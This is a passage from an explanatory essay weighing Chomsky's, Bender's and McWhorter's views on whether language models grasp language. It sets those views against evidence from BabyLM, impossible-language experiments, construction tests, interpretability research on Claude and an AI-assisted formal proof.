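Chomsky and his co-authors also say that machine learning describes and predicts but never explains. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, which is a claim about what could and couldn't happen. They regard the ability to explain as the mark of true intelligence. It may be, but the standard fits science better than it fits the understanding of ordinary sentences, since people talked about falling apples and understood what they were saying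 for thousands of years before anyone had a decent theory of gravity.

### How the two arguments differ

Bender's argument would hold even if a model's grammar were perfect. She and Koller accept that models learn a good deal of grammar from text, such as how to make verbs agree with their subjects. Perfect grammar would, however, undermine Chomsky's example about stubborn John. He could still say that the model doesn't help explain how people learn language, but that is a complaint about its value to linguistics.

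A model that learned English from as few sentences as a child hears, and couldn't learn backwards English, would answer two of Chomsky's objections. But if it learned only from sentences, it would still be in the octopus's position. A robot that learned by talking with people about the things around it might satisfy Bender. It wouldn't satisfy Chomsky if it needed far more conversation than a child hears and could learn any grammar its makers invented.

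A sceptic also can't simply combine the two arguments. Bender stresses how much children get from other people's attention, but the more they get, the harder it is to call their data "minuscule", as Chomsky does. Chomsky could answer that pointing at a dog helps a child learn the word "dog" but does little to help them understand a phrase like "too stubborn to talk to".

### McWhorter compared with Bender and Chomsky

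McWhorter is not known to have replied to Chomsky's essay or Bender's papers. He sounds most like Bender when he talks about communication. She described language to New York Magazine as "people speaking to each other, working together to achieve a joint understanding", and he told 80,000 Hours that language "emerged for conversation". But he was describing how language evolved, while she defines meaning in terms of communication, a definition he hasn't adopted. Someone could agree with him about evolution and still think that a sentence means what it conventionally means, whoever or whatever produced it.

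McWhorter and Bender also seem to want different things from translation. McWhorter complained that programs lose the tone of the diet sentence. Bender and Koller wrote that if programs trained on unmatched texts in two languages came to translate as well as those trained on matched translations, then accurate translation might not require understanding. His example therefore gives Bender little support, since her view doesn't depend on translations being bad.

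Like Chomsky, McWhorter believes that something about language is inborn. He rejects the "bizarrely complex tree structures" but not every hidden structure that Chomskyans propose. *McWhorter on Wolf on Chomsky and Everett* (2016), a blog post, quotes him on the theory that the brain first assembles "What do you want?" as "You want what?" He wrote that this "hardly seems implausible", since objects usually follow their verbs in English.

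The essay says that universal grammar restricts people to languages with an "almost mathematical elegance". McWhorter would be unlikely to use that phrase, because he regards much of grammar as clutter. But he and Chomsky may be describing different things. Chomsky looks for elegance in the underlying system, while McWhorter is mostly talking about endings, genders and irregular forms.

McWhorter and Chomsky disagree more directly about what language was for. In his 80,000 Hours interview, McWhorter rejected the idea that language arose for private thought, though he didn't name Chomsky.

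McWhorter's work on creoles also removes a possible argument for universal grammar. Bickerton's Hawaiian children were hearing full languages all along, so they aren't a striking case of learners who ended up with far more grammar than they heard. Chomsky's side can still defend the example about stubborn John, which doesn't depend on creoles.

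## The case that models do grasp language, and the evidence

Soon after Chomsky's essay appeared, people pointed out online that ChatGPT-era models interpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" correctly. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the point in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024), which he first circulated in 2023. He thinks language models have learned real syntax and something about meaning, and that their success refutes Chomsky's theory of language.

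### Piantadosi's argument and Chomsky's reply

Piantadosi regards a trained model as a theory of language. He imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared. She could write one equation that covers both possibilities:

F(*r*, α) = α · 1/*r* + (1 − α) · 1/*r*²

She then looks for the value of α that best fits her measurements. A value near 0 supports the inverse-square law and a value near 1 supports the alternative, so she chooses between two theories by fitting a number. A language model has billions of such numbers, and training searches an enormous space of possible accounts of how text works. The account it finds is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance what each number stands for.

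Piantadosi thinks this account covers meaning as well as grammar. The numbers that represent a word in the network reflect both what the word means and where it can go in a sentence, whereas Chomsky treats syntax as a separate system. Engineers also did not build in any of the grammatical principles that Chomsky's followers had called necessary.

Piantadosi makes a strong case against the claim that nobody could learn grammar without such principles. His case is weaker as an account of how children learn it, and he concedes that models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears. He predicted that models would eventually need far less, given "small architectural tweaks".

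Chomsky answered in an April 2023 email interview, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023). He called it absurd to expect systems that scan "astronomical amounts of data" to help explain how children learn, but considered this the minor problem. The major one was that they "do just as well with impossible languages" that no child could acquire in the normal way. He compared them to a physicist who lists both things that happen and things that can't, with no way to tell them apart. Both objections are about whether models explain human learning, not whether they understand English.

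### Meaning without reference

Bender's objection needs a different answer, since she can grant that a model's grammar is perfect. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that she and Koller assume words get their meaning from the things they refer to. But people understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to small squares of paper. A country could issue clear glass stamps, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and people would still know what they were. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery.

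The examples are good, but they are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than Piantadosi and Hill suppose, because Bender and Koller define meaning through what speakers intend, and people can intend to talk about justice.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal the relations between concepts because people who have those concepts wrote it, just as scientists can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produces them. Piantadosi and Hill cite one study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, and another in which models needed only a few examples linked to the world to match their internal arrangement to the real one. Bender could reply that a learner with only text never gets those examples, but if a few are enough, her octopus was missing less than the story suggests.

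"Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models" concedes that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment couldn't pick out a coconut. It compares the octopus to people who lived before anyone knew that water was H₂O, who already meant something by "water" and came to mean more. The paper also argues that a model's sentences have a kind of intent, because they come from internal states with conceptual roles, and that models probably do some implicit planning. The argument about intent is the weakest part of the paper, because Bender's definition is about communicating something to someone, and a system could plan its next sentence without wanting to do that.

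Another defence still requires reference but allows a speaker to borrow it from other people. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has used his name for generations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in a similar way. The octopus, which listened to two English speakers for years, might also inherit it, unless belonging to a community takes more than listening. The same book cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

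Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, say that models have learned a good deal of real grammatical structure, but deliberately leave open whether that amounts to understanding. One of their examples is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one every time the subject was plural, and 79 per cent of the time when it was singular. People asked to produce such verbs get 85 per cent right.

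A model might have learned this by copying common phrases, so Futrell and Mahowald also describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues that controlled the training text. Every subject in that text stood right next to its verb, so the text fit a rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun as well as it fit the rule that the verb agrees with its subject. The trained models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table", as an English speaker would, even though they had no examples of that kind to copy.

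### A child's ration of text

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests Chomsky's "minor" problem. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. By age five, children have heard roughly 50 million words, while commercial models train on trillions. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5.

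*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it compared scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million, while individual people score about 0.9. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 32 models entered in 2025 matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP but fell short of people on GLUE, a set of broader language tasks.

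The 2026 round added a multilingual category, as *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced. By September its best English score was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which also reports 85.97 per cent for a French-only model on a similar French test, though scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable.

Small models do much worse on the sentences in Chomsky's argument. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is". Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, and more text didn't help. Models also got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or of Wikipedia, which suggests that they don't learn the way children do. A model may also go through its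 text ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shown that universal grammar is necessary. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, doubts that such experiments could settle the question. A learner that forms questions by moving words could move the wrong "is". Most language models don't move words, so they should favor the right question because it looks more like ordinary text, and success would prove little. This makes the small models' failure more surprising. Piantadosi's prediction has come true for much of grammar, but not yet for this part of it.

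One BabyLM category is relevant to Bender's claim that children need other people to learn language. Its models could learn from the feedback of a larger teacher model, but they generally did worse than models trained on text without feedback. This is a poor test of her claim, because the teacher was another language model and there were no physical objects for both models to process.

### Languages no child could learn

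In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested Chomsky's "major" problem by training GPT-2 from scratch on English and on distorted versions of it. Some versions had shuffled or reversed words, and others placed a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English most easily, contrary to what Chomsky had said.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar result. A small GPT-2 model ended with an average penalty of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an odd-or-even rule for negation, and 1.81 on a reversed version. So the model typically gave the right next piece of text a probability of about 44 per cent in natural language and 16 per cent in the reversed version. The study trained only one model on each version, so the gaps might change with another run.

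Critics have found serious problems with the original experiment. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the hardest language consisted of randomly shuffled words and so had no structure to learn. Its literature review found that models often learn impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the impossible languages that are harder to learn are only more complex or random. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of the languages arbitrary, because no linguistic principle determines how much worse one is than another. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. Each real language behaved much like its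 own distorted versions, and GPT-2 often learned a distorted version more easily.

Chomsky's "just as well" is too strong, since random word order is clearly harder for a model. But the later studies support his main point that GPT-2 doesn't distinguish possible from impossible languages in the way he thinks children do. It is less certain that people distinguish them that way. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which German speakers learned real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented, supposedly impossible ones, such as putting the negative after the third unit of the sentence. They learned both kinds equally accurately, although the real rules activated a brain area associated with language and the invented ones activated other areas. The participants were adults who already had a language, so the experiment can't show what an infant would do.

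### "The longer, the better"

Grammar tests like BLiMP mostly concern form. McWhorter's example "The longer, the better" allows a more direct test of meaning, since anyone who understands the pattern can draw a conclusion from it. *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (Weissweiler et al., 2022) tested three models of the BERT family this way. All three could distinguish real examples of the pattern from sentences that merely looked similar, but they failed to use its meaning to solve problems like this one: the stronger you are, the faster you are; Terry is stronger than John; so will Terry be faster or slower than John?

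Those models are now very old. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that even BabyLM models, which are trained on little text, learn a wide range of constructions. Their method examines how a construction affects the words a model expects, so it tests whether the model recognises a pattern more than whether it can reason with it. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested models on both the form and the meaning of phrases like "He can't walk, let alone run". Models trained on a human-sized amount of text were sensitive to the form of "let alone", even when the researchers had removed related constructions from the training text, but they didn't get its meaning right.

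Larger models do better but can still make mistakes. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Scivetti and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's o1 on sentences with the same grammatical shape but different constructional meanings. Scores were more than 40 per cent lower than on an easier task. OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since, so that figure is little evidence about the models of late 2026. The results from small models are more informative, because they show that a learner can acquire the form of a construction well before its meaning. A child who knew only when "let alone" sounds right, but not what it means, wouldn't yet have learned the construction.

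### Concepts shared between languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sort of inner language that Wiblin had asked McWhorter about. They built a simplified copy of the model's workings out of "features", which are patterns of activity that they could link to a recognisable idea, such as smallness. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer.

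Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness and some for the idea of an opposite. Other features tracked which language the answer should be in. The researchers then altered each group of features separately. When they replaced "opposite" with "synonym", the model gave a word meaning "little", and when they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave a word meaning "cold", in each case in the language of the question. So the features helped produce the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

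Sceptics had used almost the same question, the opposite of "down", as an example of mindlessly filling in a blank. Claude, at least, fills in the blank by doing something more like applying the idea of an opposite to the idea of smallness.

This answers a good part of Wiblin's question. A layer between the languages breaks a request into more basic parts, much as he suggested. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, which addresses McWhorter's question about whether such a layer could ever settle while new text kept arriving. The layer also doesn't depend entirely on "translated sources". Piantadosi and Hill cite work that matched word representations from different languages, and translated between them, without being told which words corresponded.

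Wiblin also asked whether the inner concepts would differ from those of any human language. The experiment is less help with this question because the researchers recognised features by linking them to ideas they already had, so they were more likely to find a familiar concept such as smallness than one nobody has a word for. Their method also captured only a fraction of the model's computation and gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

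### Analysing sentences and proving theorems

Chomsky and his co-authors complained that ChatGPT couldn't explain the rules of English syntax. In *Large Linguistic Models* (first circulated in 2023 and later extended to newer models), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes gave several models the kind of work linguistics students do, asking them to draw tree diagrams of sentences, find ambiguities, and analyse clauses nested inside other clauses. OpenAI's o1 correctly analysed the sentence "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology" and then added another layer of nesting. It also drew two different trees for "Rowan fed his pet chicken", one in which the chicken is the pet and one in which the pet is fed chicken.

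A model could have been trained on many textbook analyses of English, so the researchers also made up 30 small languages, whose rules couldn't have been in the training data, and asked for the rules governing their sounds. O1 did far better than the other models on this task and on the trees.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he found it with Claude. He guided the approach, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he said (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*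 (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. Chomsky and his co-authors wanted machines to establish what could and couldn't be the case, and a proof does that for numbers, though not for physical objects such as apples.

Language models can no longer believably be described as "merely imitating" if that means repeating stored sentences or stitching pieces of them together. There was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate. Ahuja's small models provide more modest evidence for the same conclusion, but with much better control over what the models had seen.

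But Bender defines understanding in terms of what a speaker wants to get across. Lean can check a proof without understanding what a prime number is, so by her definition a correct proof, however long and difficult, is still form. She can say the same about the features in Claude, which are relations among numbers inside a network. She and Koller did allow that the results of running a program could give a learner partial grounding, and the results from a proof checker may be similar. That would connect a model to the proof checker, but not to what a person wants.

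### The results that bear on McWhorter's views

McWhorter has not commented on any of these experiments, so we can only infer how they bear on his views. The agreement tests probably matter least to him, because they check whether a verb matches "keys" or "cabinet", and he considers that part of grammar clutter.

The BabyLM results fit reasonably well with McWhorter's belief in a modest inborn capacity for language, since models without a built-in universal grammar learn most of what BLiMP tests. But the models get some help because their text is already split into pieces, which is something like the chunking that McWhorter thinks is inborn. The models' failures with questions also mean that people could still have more inborn structure than he expects.

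The experiments on "let alone" make his account harder to use in the models' favour. He says people learn constructions through exposure, and he counts meaning as part of a construction. Models given roughly as much exposure as a person learned the form of "let alone" but not its meaning.

McWhorter's view that thought comes before language gets unexpected support from Piantadosi, who cites patients with aphasia. They have lost much of their language through brain damage but can often still reason, do arithmetic and find their way around. Piantadosi also argued in 2023 that language models were the reverse, with excellent syntax and poor reasoning. That would have given sceptics an example of fluent language with little thought behind it, but the models of 2026 no longer fit the description. Claude's shared features suggest that a model, like a person on McWhorter's account, can have concepts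 that belong to no particular language. However, Claude got these concepts from text, so in its case language came first.
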